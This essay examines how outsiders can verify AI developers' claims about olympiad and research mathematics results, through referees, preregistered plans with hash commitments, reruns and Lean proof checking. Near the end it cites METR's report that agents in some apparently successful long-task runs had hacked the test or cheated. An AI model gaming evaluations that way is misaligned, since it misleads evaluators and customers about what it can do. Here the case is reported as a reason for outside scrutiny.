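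The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize is an example. XTX Markets, which does not sell AI models, set up the $10 million fund in 2023 to encourage an openly available system that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Entrants submit their code to the contest platform Kaggle, which runs it on its own machines, without internet access and within a fixed time, on problems the entrants have not seen. The answers are whole numbers, so a computer can mark them. Winners must publish their code and may use only openly available models. A team called Numina won the first progress prize in 2024 by solving 29 of 50 problems, and a team from NVIDIA won the second in 2025 with 34.

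This arrangement fixes nearly every condition that was in dispute at the 2025 olympiad: computing power, time, human help and the number of final answers. But the test is narrower. A whole-number answer does not show whether the reasoning was valid, and the ban on closed models excludes the systems that most people want to know about. Google's closed models cannot enter, so the company has less at stake there than in Kaggle's Game Arena.

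The AI track at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) allows closed models. Entrants run their models on their own machines and declare what tools and help they used. IOAI's server can enforce the limit on submissions but not the rule against human corrections, because a corrected answer looks like any other submission.

The jury partly makes up for this by checking a result before it awards a medal. If a new run without the developer's staff scores about as well, the original score did not depend on their help or on one lucky run. Entrants may also nominate jurors, which brings in people who understand the systems, but the check is worth much less if jurors can vote on an entry from the company that nominated them.

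### Verifiable tests and internal models

A referee who wants to control every condition usually has to exclude models that the developer has not released.

| Test | Who runs the system | Internal models | Check on human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February | Participants | Allowed | None |
| First Proof, June and October | Organisers | Excluded | Organisers send the problems once and publish the logs |
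| AIMO Prize | Kaggle | Excluded | Code runs offline on Kaggle's machines |
| IOAI's AI track | Entrants | Ranked, but no medals | Declarations, and a repeat by the jury before any medal |

The exclusion affected First Proof's results. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, reports that in February companies' internal efforts had done far better than their public models, though under opaque conditions. Wang (王, 2026), in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*, a Chinese summary of Nature's coverage, reports that in June the rule kept out Aletheia, a system Google had built for mathematics. OpenAI was the only large company to enter. The June scores are therefore good evidence of what a mathematician with a few thousand dollars could get from public models that month, but only a lower bound on what any AI system could do.

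The organisers never meant to measure the second of these. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that they wanted to inform mathematicians and the public about models "that are in principle available to them", adding in a footnote that this assumed sufficient funding. They also wanted total clarity about prompts and human involvement, and concluded that they could get it only by running every test themselves. This is a good reason for the rule. But newspapers report such scores as the state of AI, and readers who accept that description will underestimate what AI can do.

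In October, First Proof finished running its five systems on a Monday, and the next day OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and claimed full or partial solutions to 372 of them. First Proof's problems, by contrast, already had human proofs of at most 12 pages. But OpenAI had run the model itself, and it published the prompts for only ten of the results. The more important news that week therefore came from outside the refereed tests, with little information about how the model produced most of its proofs.

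A referee could test an internal model under supervision. ARC Prize did something like this with the preview of o3, although OpenAI chose the computing power and nobody could repeat the test after the preview became unavailable. First Proof's organisers were initially open to the idea, and in their February paper they offered to make agreements with developers to test models on the second set of questions before publishing it. The developer would have to let the organisers send the problems and keep the logs, and the public would have to trust the organisers' account of a system it could not use. A separate table for such results, like IOAI's ranking without medals, would let readers see both kinds of evidence without confusing them.

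Refereeing on this scale also takes a lot of expert time. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that one of the main findings of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about one and a half days of expert work for each. At that rate, OpenAI's 372 results would take about 570 days of expert work, even if the proofs were as short as First Proof's.

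## Registering the plan before the result is known

Preregistration is cheaper than an outside referee and works for internal models too. The developer fixes and time-stamps its test plan, including what counts as success, before it knows the result. It still runs the test itself, but readers can compare what it reports with what it planned.

### What a fixed plan prevents

Without a fixed plan, a developer can choose its measure of success after seeing the results. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, give an example from research on how social-media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of reposts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tries both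 can publish the first as a success and leave out the second.

A developer can also stop testing when the score looks good. Suppose its program plays 20 games against an equally strong opponent, with no draws. The program has a 25% chance of finishing at least four games ahead, but a 38% chance of being four ahead at some point, so a developer that can end the match at any time will get this convincing lead more often. If there is no limit on the number of games, the program is certain to reach that lead eventually.

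The third problem is failed runs that nobody hears about, like the unpublished drug trials in Oostrom's study. If a developer has registered a run publicly, people can at least ask what happened to it.

AI experiments leave a lot of room for such choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows this with a test of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Vaccaro ran 2,430 defensible versions of the test, varying the model, the prompt, the question and the treatment of outliers. In some, the effect was stronger than it typically is in people. In others there was no effect, or the estimates moved away from the number.

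Vaccaro argues that rerunning the published version of an AI experiment does not reveal the versions a researcher tried and dropped. This answers the objection that AI experiments are so cheap that sceptics can rerun them. The objection is weaker still for internal models, because outsiders cannot rerun experiments on them at all.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. All 25 later trials were listed in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

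Some other explanations fit poorly. Trials used a placebo as the comparison about as often in both periods, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which, if anything, should have made success more likely. Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 registered trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Researchers who had not declared a main outcome could have presented one of those benefits as their finding.

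This doesn't prove that registration caused the change. Every later trial was in the registry and no earlier one was, so the comparison cannot separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin state that their design does not allow causal conclusions. In their list of trials, 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened, so those researchers probably could not register before they started, though they could before they knew the results.

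Psychologists have a stricter form of preregistration called a registered report. A journal reviews the question and the method before the researchers collect data, and if it accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

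Here too the groups may have differed from the start, because researchers choose whether to write a registered report and may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt. Scheel and colleagues call reduced publication bias or fewer false positives a plausible factor, and the comparison cannot support a much stronger claim.

A registered report also combines a fixed plan with guaranteed publication, and the guarantee may matter more. When psychologists matched 193 studies that had only a preregistered plan with 193 similar studies that had none, the average share of positive results was 69% with a plan and 68% without. The two comparisons counted results differently, so they don't establish which matters more. But they suggest that the most valuable part of an AI developer's plan would be a promise to publish the score even if it is bad.

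### Proposals and early uses in AI

Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried a version of registered reports in 2020 and 2021, in which reviewers judged proposals before the authors ran the experiments. The practice did not become standard. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration and argues that they should.

Hofman and colleagues designed a two-part form. Researchers fill in the first part before training a model, stating the question, the data, the measure of success and the baselines. They fill in the second before the final test, giving the model's details and saying whether they have already looked at the test data.

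Six doctoral students tried the form on a practice problem, predicting depression in teenagers from a survey. One decided during training that there was a better way to fill in missing values, but kept to the registered method. The interviewers then asked what the students would do if the final score was disappointing. Three said they would change the model and use the test data again, which the form was meant to prevent. Two of those three thought they should be able to keep updating the registration. Six students are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that someone can fill in the form correctly without understanding its purpose.

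The fullest proposal for preregistering AI evaluations is *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. At the end of the third of its six phases, evaluators submit their goals, methods and planned analysis to a time-stamped repository. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report that explains any departures from the plan. The plan may be public or private. The protocol does not yet have its own repository, and the paper describes it as poorly suited to evaluations with very short timelines.

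Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute preregisters its own evaluations, and that RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommend preregistration as a gold standard. In early 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments on draft guidance for benchmark tests of language models. ExecutiveGov reports that evaluators following the draft would begin by documenting what they are trying to measure.

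Few evaluators seem to have followed this advice. Reuel and colleagues' records of 635 benchmarks each include a field for a link to a preregistration, and it is empty in every one. They created the field themselves and filled in most of each record automatically, so they could have missed some plans. First Proof's contributors wrote statements before the test, but those described the problems, not the developers' plans.

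Some small teams have preregistered tests of their own systems. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) describes a content-writing system whose makers fixed the test data, the scoring rules and the stopping rule in advance. They also limited how often they could modify the system, and they kept all failed attempts.

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested an AI system that reviews computer code. Kwon fixed the scoring method and sealed four predictions before seeing the results, and two of the predictions turned out to be wrong. One version of the system found 22 of 24 planted defects and another found 14. The difference looked statistically significant until Kwon accounted for the 24 trials being three runs on each of eight cases. The sealed predictions would not have exposed that problem, which was in the statistics.

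Manifund's *PRML* is a fundraising page by the developer of PRML, a tool for registering such plans. The developer read all 29 case studies published by a Singapore programme that asks participants to disclose their pass thresholds, and found that readers could work out the rule for passing in only three. Although the developer has an interest in showing that the tool meets a need, they also report an objection from an assurance firm, which said its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. The developer says hardly anyone uses such tools yet.

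### A registration form for an olympiad demonstration

Suppose a company wants to show that an internal model can win gold at the next International Mathematical Olympiad, and will hire its own markers. It could register a plan like this one, with numbers chosen only as examples, before the students sit the first paper.

| Field | Entry in the plan | What the entry rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprint | A hash of the file that contains the trained model | Switching models after a bad first day |
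| Harness | A hash of the code and all prompts, with no changes between papers | Rewriting prompts to suit the problems |
| Attempt budget | 64 candidate proofs per problem, one submitted; one restart if a server fails | Adding attempts until one succeeds |
| Computing limit | 2,000 processor-hours in total; four and a half hours per paper | Spending three days on a hard problem |
| Human help | None once the problems arrive; no internet access | Staff choosing the best proof |
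| Markers | Three named mathematicians with no ties to the company; the lowest mark counts | Looking for a more lenient panel |
| Success threshold | The official gold boundary | Deciding later that silver was the goal |
| Earlier tests | Scores on the last five olympiads and the number of harnesses tried | Presenting a much-rehearsed system as a first attempt |
| Publication | All proofs and marks within 14 days, whatever the score | Keeping quiet about a bad result |

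The gold boundary changes from year to year, so the company has to specify in its plan whether it means the official boundary or a fixed number. The rule on restarts would have settled the question of retries at First Proof before it arose.

The field for earlier tests follows Vaccaro's template, in which researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. It is fine for a team to try fifteen prompts, but readers should know that it picked the best one.

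The model fingerprint is the hardest entry for outsiders to use. Changing a single number in the model would change the fingerprint, but only someone with the model file can calculate it. The entry becomes useful if the company later releases the model or lets an auditor inspect it.

### How a hash commits a developer to a secret plan

A company that does not want rivals to read its plan before the contest can publish a cryptographic hash of the plan instead. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, and the same text always gives the same string. A common one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. Its output begins 2cf24dba for "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello". Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so the company cannot write a different plan later and pass it off as the original.

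There is no known way to calculate the text from the hash either, but a rival could guess. If everyone knew the plan except for an attempt budget between 1 and 10,000, a computer could hash all 10,000 possible plans in less than a second and see which one matched. The company prevents this by putting a long random string r in front of the plan and publishing

h = SHA-256(r followed by the plan).

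With 128 random bits, a rival would have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 strings for each possible plan. After the contest, the company publishes r and the plan, and anyone can calculate the hash and check that it equals h.

The hash does not show when the company wrote the plan. A company could run the test, write a plan that fits the result, hash it and put last month's date on the page. An independent party therefore has to record the date. PRML gets a signed timestamp for each hash from an outside authority, and a post on a public site that the company cannot edit or backdate would serve a similar purpose. According to Manifund, the timestamp shows only that "the bar was locked first", not that a result is correct.

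### What a developer can still do

The biggest loophole is that a developer can rehearse in private, adjusting the system until it passes the test, then register the successful version and run it again in public. Vaccaro proposes that researchers declare they have not begun collecting data, but accepts that they could lie. Carro and colleagues suggest letting outsiders comment on the plan and request small changes, because a run completed beforehand would not match the revised plan.

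Neither a timestamp nor a public registry can show whether a developer rehearsed before registering its plan. Using problems that nobody has seen before the day of the test prevents such a rehearsal, though the developer can still practise on old problems, as students do. For an olympiad, the developer would have to register its plan before the students opened the first paper. If it registered only on receiving the problems, after the students' exam, it could already have found them elsewhere and tested its system on them.

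Researchers can also keep the same problems and wait for new models. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), researchers tried their method on 14 existing models and registered the full plan on 25 March 2026. They then applied the method to six models that came out afterwards. This works well for outsiders, who cannot try the test on a model before its release. It would not restrain a developer, which has access to its next model long before the public does and could train it for the registered test.

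Teams can disclose which runs they did before registering their plan. The plan for *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), frozen on 3 October, records three training runs as already done and ten more as still to come.

A developer can also register many plans and reveal one. Suppose it publishes eight hashes, for plans with success thresholds of 21, 24, 27 and so on up to 42 points. After the contest, it reveals the plan with the highest threshold it reached and says nothing about the rest. If it scored above 20, it will appear to have predicted its success. Registering several models and announcing only the winner gives the same kind of advantage that Meta could gain from its many variants on Chatbot Arena.

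A public registry can stop a developer from filing several sealed plans and opening only the one that fits the result, which unseen problems do not prevent. Each entry would need the developer's name and a date by which the plan must be opened, so that unopened plans count against the developer. A contest organiser could go further and accept only one plan per entrant.

A public registry also makes unpublished results easier to notice, though it can't force anyone to publish. Kaplan and Irvin looked for the main results of 84 large heart trials and found that researchers had never published them for ten of the trials. They could count the missing results because they had a list of the trials the institute had funded, but nobody has such a list for AI demonstrations.

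Departures from the plan are harder to catch. Readers can see whether a company used the markers it named and published on time, but not whether it generated 640 candidate proofs instead of 64 or whether an engineer chose among them, since this happens on the company's own machines. PRML's developer says the tool's main technical gap is that it does not link a registered plan to evidence from the run. Until someone closes that gap, the reliable way to enforce these parts of a plan is for a referee to run the system, as First Proof does.

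A developer can also follow its plan exactly and still run an unfair test. DeepMind could have registered Stockfish's small hash memory and fixed minute per move before the 2017 match, and the chess programmers' objections would have been just as strong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends preregistering the criteria for a decision, but argues that no reform of method can remove a conflict of interest and that doing so requires independent evaluation. A public plan at least lets critics object to the conditions while the developer can still change them.

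## Repeating the result and checking the output

Once a developer has announced a result, outsiders can check it by rerunning the same system, trying to get the same result from a different system, or examining the output without running anything. Suppose a company says its model proved a hard theorem overnight, without human help.

| Check | What outsiders need | What a success establishes | What stays open |
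|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the same system | The model, its harness and its settings | The system can prove the theorem, at a known cost | Whether anyone helped in the announced run |
| Trying another system | A comparable system and the same problem | AI can prove the theorem | Whether the company's model did, and how |
| Checking the output | The proof | The theorem is true | Who or what found the proof, and after how many attempts |

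Rerunning a system gives the most information, but one rerun is not enough because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose one system reaches a gold-medal score in nine runs out of ten, and another in one run out of ten. Either could have produced a single gold medal for an announcement. If outsiders run each system three times, the first has a 97% chance of reaching gold at least twice, while the second has a 3% chance.

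### Public models on the 2025 olympiad problems

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google DeepMind could run the models that scored 35 points at the 2025 IMO. Outsiders instead gave the same problems to models that anyone could use.

MathArena, a project that tests language models on new mathematics competitions, found that none of the models it tested on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) earned even a bronze medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that MathArena collected four answers to each problem from each model. For each answer, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against one another in a knockout, and human graders then marked the winner. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model available before the contest, earned 31.6% of the points, or about 13 out of 42, while a bronze medal required 19.

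*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) reported that the same model could solve five of the six problems inside a harness. In the harness, the model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it with a second allowance of about 32,000 tokens for reasoning. It then grades the solution by listing errors and gaps, revises it, and grades it again. The harness accepts a proof only if it passes the grading step five times. xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 later solved the same five problems in this harness, and all three models failed on the sixth.

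Huang and Yang name no outside grader, and the model that wrote each proof also graded it. However, they published the proofs in full, so any mathematician can grade them. They report an accuracy of 85.7%, but five problems out of six is 83.3%. A score of 85.7% would require 36 points, one more than five complete solutions earn, and Gemini's answer to the sixth problem was wrong. An outside grader might have caught this minor error.

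Huang and Yang also gave Gemini some help at first, telling it to use induction on Problem 1, which no public model had solved in MathArena's test, and analytic geometry on Problem 2. Choosing a method is part of solving an olympiad problem, so these hints gave Gemini part of the solution. The researchers later removed the hints, changed nothing else and still got correct solutions, but with more computation. How much more is unclear, because they say only that they ran the procedure "some number of times".

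MathArena then provided better evidence by running the published code itself. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang had released the harness, so they had not seen the problems when they designed it. The model scored 57.7% on its own and 94.5% inside the harness, which would have ranked 92nd and third among the 434 human participants. This result supports their claim that the harness improves the model's proofs, but it does not show whether they marked the olympiad problems correctly.

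### Why a later success cannot confirm earlier conditions

Huang and Yang's result made the companies' scores more believable. If a public model could solve five of the problems with a good harness, it is less surprising that a stronger internal model could too.

Bayes' rule shows how far this reasoning goes. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the ratio

P(new evidence if the claim is true) / P(new evidence if the claim is false).

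Suppose a sceptic gives even odds that some AI system of mid-2025 could solve five of the problems. If Huang and Yang's success is nine times as likely when this is true as when it is false, their success raises the odds to nine to one, a probability of 90%. But it barely changes the sceptic's odds that OpenAI's model wrote only one proof per problem, because Huang and Yang would have had about the same chance of success whether that model wrote one proof or ten thousand.

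The evidence makes human help slightly less likely, since a company whose model can solve the problems has less reason to cheat. But it doesn't make it less likely that the companies used many attempts and a lot of computing power. Huang and Yang's success fits well with such heavy use, since they needed repeated rounds of grading and revision.

These conditions affect what the companies' scores show about reliability. Epoch AI argued that the 2025 contest revealed little about new abilities, because five of the problems were no harder than ones AI systems had already solved and the sixth was far harder. It considered reliability the real accomplishment, since each model was allowed a single submission and its five proofs had no logical gaps. But a system that writes one proof and gets it right is more reliable than one that writes hundreds and picks well, and the submitted proofs don't show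 which happened.

### Deedy Das's test of the 2026 problems

After the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four AI systems himself, according to AFP. He reported on LinkedIn that Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and a system from the start-up Axiom Math all scored 42 out of 42. "The frontier of AI has officially moved well past IMO math," he wrote. AFP did not say who graded the answers.

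Das is a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns stakes in two of the four developers. Menlo first invested in Anthropic in 2023, led a funding round a year later, and has taken part in every round since, according to the firm's *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026). The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026) puts the stake at about $14 billion. In March 2026 Menlo also led a $200 million investment in Axiom Math and took a board seat, as it announced in *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026). AFP identified Das as a Menlo partner but did not mention either stake.

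Das therefore had a conflict of interest, but there is little sign that it affected the scores. He gave the same perfect score to OpenAI and to Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, and Menlo's June list of its AI investments includes neither company. An investor in AI does still benefit when people believe that the olympiad is now too easy for AI. The bigger weakness is that readers cannot tell how strict the marking was.

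A second test, reported in Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, gave somewhat different scores. Cline, which makes a coding agent, ran eight models on the 2026 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol again scored 42, but Claude Fable 5 got 41 and Kimi K3 only 35. Cline gave each model several attempts and counted its best score on each problem, which should have raised the scores. Kimi K3 may have done worse because of the harness or the settings, or Cline's markers may have been stricter than Das's. Cline published the solutions, so someone could mark them again to find out how much the marking affected the scores.

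Cline's test used AI models to mark the proofs, without telling them whose proofs they were. In its headline result, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, scored 30 points, one above the gold-medal cutoff. NVIDIA's AI markers had overrated its failed proofs at the same olympiad by about two points in total, so a one-point margin is too small to rely on. The 12-cent cost covers only the model's best run, not the attempts that Cline discarded.

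Shortly before the 2025 contest, Joseph Myers (2025), one of the mathematicians who had marked Google DeepMind's solutions in 2024, wrote that the coordinators who marked the students' work on a problem should also mark the AI system's. He added that a system that makes many attempts should choose for itself which ones the coordinators read. Among the outsiders, MathArena came closest to this procedure. It used human graders and had models pick their own best solutions, but its graders used their own marking scheme.

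### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker removes most disputes about how a proof should be marked. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, points out that people can also export the proof and check it with separate software.

Axiom Math's system, AxiomProver, writes its proofs in Lean, so its perfect score depends less on trusting a marker than the other three perfect scores Das reported.

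Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that researchers give AxiomProver a problem in ordinary language and the model translates it into Lean before proving it. If the translation leaves out a condition or adds a convenient assumption, Lean's kernel will still accept a valid proof, even though the theorem proved is not the one the researchers asked about.

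Olympiad problems that require finding an answer are especially awkward to translate. Problem 1 in 2025 was to find which numbers *k* allow a certain arrangement of lines, and the answer is 0, 1 and 3. If a person writes that answer into the formal statement, the system only has to prove it, whereas students had to find it first. If the statement leaves a blank for the answer, a system might fill it with "all *k* for which the arrangement exists", which is true but only repeats the question. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers noted that all five of that year's non-geometry problems were of this kind. He published Lean versions of the problems and argued that developers who did not share a common version would deserve criticism for "evading comparability".

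Checking statements is much less work than checking proofs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI released Lean proofs of ten results that an internal model had found. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader checking the translation into Lean has to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. OpenAI also listed the axioms behind each result. Readers need that list because Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a file could assume the result it is supposed to prove.

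### What a checked proof leaves out

AxiomProver's results on the 2025 Putnam, a mathematics exam for North American undergraduates, show how checked proofs can be used to support an overstated claim. Menlo announced that Axiom had scored "a perfect 12/12" and called this the sixth perfect score in 98 years. But Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the system solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days, and it marks the late solutions with asterisks. All twelve proofs are valid, but the five people with perfect scores solved every problem within the exam's time limit.

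According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), an official Putnam proctor sent the company the problems as each part of the exam began, so the starting time does not rest on the company's word alone. Axiom also reports that AxiomProver took 110 minutes and used 7 million tokens on the first problem, but readers cannot confirm either figure from the Lean file.

Checking the output also doesn't reveal whether humans helped. Axiom Math describes its proof of a conjecture by Bachmann and van Ittersum as the product of "weeks of human–AI collaboration", with the main theorems verified in Lean. Lean would have accepted the same file whether AxiomProver or the mathematicians had produced it alone, so readers have to rely on the company's account of the collaboration.

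The cost of OpenAI's ten results was also unclear. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 in total at the prices of its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. That sounds like a total for all ten. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to mean $2,000 per problem, which would make the total ten times as much. He also noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving them.

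### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave more information about failures when it released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026, which cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had tried. The model was again unreleased, so outsiders could check the manuscripts but not repeat the work.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, November 2026, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*). The remaining nearly 400 need human readers. OpenAI warned in the release that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

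Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours because of a sign error. That is 0.4% of the collection, but people could not have read most of it by then. The eventual error rate could be several times higher and still leave hundreds of valid new results.

Expert marking would take an estimated 570 days at First Proof's pace. If the share of results with checkable code is also about 45%, proof checkers would cut that to a little over 300 days, plus the time to read the formal statements. In May, OpenAI had one important proof to check and sent it privately to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. Nobody can give 372 results that much attention in a few weeks.

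Counting the failures also raises the amount of computing behind each result. According to Chen, OpenAI estimated that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. If the unsolved problems took as much computing as the solved ones, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 12,000 hours on 4,000 problems, or 32 hours for each of the 372 results. A mathematician who used three hours of computing on one problem would have had roughly a 9% chance of getting a result, assuming that the problem was typical of OpenAI's list.

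### Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzymes

Outside mathematics, too, people may accept an AI system's output and still dispute how the system produced it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use as a defence against viruses and biologists use to edit genes. In early October nobody knew what the new enzyme system does.

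Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them.

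If the Copenhagen team did find the same system, that is further evidence that the system is real, but it is also the reason for doubting Anthropic's account of the search. Two groups searching the same public databases may well find the same thing independently. In its statement, Anthropic answers the suspicion of copying but does not address how much its biologists steered the agents. Checking that would require the full prompts and logs, because studying the enzymes cannot show where people told the agents to look.

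### What a rerun needs

To let outsiders repeat a demonstration properly, a developer would have to release:

- the model, or access to a frozen version that the developer promises not to change;
- the harness and every prompt, including any hints;
- the settings, such as reasoning effort, time limits and tools;
- the number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them;
- the computing power the run used;
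- the problems exactly as the system received them, including any formal translation;
- the outputs, the marks and the instructions to the markers;
- logs of all runs, including failures, and a record of what people did.

NVIDIA's released olympiad system comes close to this standard, though a full rerun takes thousands of processor-hours. Access through a company's website is often not enough to repeat a result. Huang and Yang left out three stronger models, including GPT-5 Pro, because their harness could not call them automatically. They also could not turn off the models' web search, and solutions to the olympiad problems were online by then.

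Outsiders can check the output even if the model stays secret, and a proof checker can do most of the checking if the output is a formal proof. Outsiders can also try to get the same result from public models, or rebuild the method, as the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero did with AlphaZero's. None of this confirms how a company got its original result, which is the problem the IMO's president described in 2025 when he said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods.

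An outsider can close part of that gap by supervising a new run on fresh problems. A good score would show that the secret model can do this kind of work under known conditions, but it would not show how the announced run went.

The developer can also release the model later, but a rerun counts only if outsiders know they have the same model. The version of OpenAI's o3 on sale in April 2025 was not the one that had set the records in December 2024. If the developer published a hash of the model file on the day of the demonstration, outsiders could check that their copy matches.

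## What could make developers accept outside conditions

Referees, registered plans and reruns all depend on the developer's cooperation while its model is unreleased. But a developer that runs its own test can choose favourable conditions and leave a bad score unreported, so it needs a reason to give up those advantages.

A simple calculation shows how good the reason has to be. Suppose a developer has probability p of a good result under its own conditions and q under a referee's. A good result is worth w to it if it staged the test itself and W if a referee ran the test. A bad result costs nothing in private but L in public, and working with the referee costs c in staff time, delay and possible leaks. The developer gains by accepting the referee if

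qW − (1 − q)L − c > pw.

If p is 90%, q is 60% and a public failure does no harm (c = 0), a refereed success must be worth more than 1.5 times as much as a self-staged one. If a public failure does harm equal to half the value of a self-staged success, the figure rises to 1.83. These numbers are invented, but outsiders can try to change each quantity. An official medal raises W, for example, and sceptical news coverage lowers w.

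### What contest organisers can withhold

Contest organisers have the most power while only they have the problems. First Proof could insist on running every system itself because entrants had no other way to get its questions in time. Once an olympiad's problems are public, anyone can stage a test with them, as Das and Cline did in 2026. The IMO could not hold OpenAI to an embargo in 2025, partly because the company had its own markers and did not need official ones.

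After that, organisers still control the official marks and the awards, and companies value them, as Xiaohongshu's emphasis on the IMO's official judging shows. In return for such a mark, the IMO could ask companies to disclose details such as the number of candidate proofs and the computing power used. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence already awards medals only if the model is public and the result is repeatable.

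An organiser could also insist on publishing every entrant's score. That would end selective announcements, but it would also raise L, and a company that doubts its system might stay away. A compromise is to publish the number of entrants and the spread of their scores without names.

Contest organisers' power to set conditions is shrinking as AI systems move from contest problems to open research problems. OpenAI didn't need an organiser's permission to try 4,000 unsolved mathematics problems, or a medal to get attention for the results.

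### What journals and reporters can ask

A journal can refuse a paper that leaves out the number of attempts or the help people gave. But journal review usually comes after the announcement has had its effect, as it did with Google DeepMind's AlphaProof.

Reporters act sooner, but an outlet that holds a story until the developer answers its questions may lose it to a competitor. The outlet can instead publish on time and state what the developer has not disclosed. "OpenAI did not say how many solutions its system generated" is about as short as "under the same conditions as the students" and gives readers more information. Reporters can also name conflicts of interest, such as Menlo's stakes in two of the developers whose systems Das tested.

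### What customers and investors can demand

Customers can try a released model on their own work, but for an internal model they depend on the developer's figures. In theory, they could force the developer to have those figures checked simply by assuming the worst about unchecked ones.

Suppose five companies have systems that would score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on a refereed test. Each company knows its own system's score, but customers know only the range. If nobody takes the test, customers expect each system to score 70, so the two best companies gain by taking it. Customers then expect an average of 60 from the other three, so the company with 70 takes the test as well, and then the company with 60. Only the worst system remains untested, so customers can tell that it is the worst.

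The pressure weakens if the test is expensive. If the test costs as much as 12 points are worth to a company, the companies with 90 and 80 still take it, but the one with 70 would gain only 10 points, so it stays out, as do the two below it. The argument fails if customers don't know that a refereed test exists, or if they accept a reason for avoiding it, such as trade secrets.

Another reason for customers to want an outsider to read the records of a run is that the AI agent may have cheated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reports in *Progress Report March* (2026) that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the test or cheated in another way. A developer that checks only the final score can announce such a run as a success without knowing that the agent cheated.

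### Advertising and securities law

In the United States, advertising law requires companies to have evidence for objective claims about their products, and securities law forbids them to mislead investors about facts that matter to an investment. A contest score is an objective claim, so a company that invented one would be taking a legal risk.

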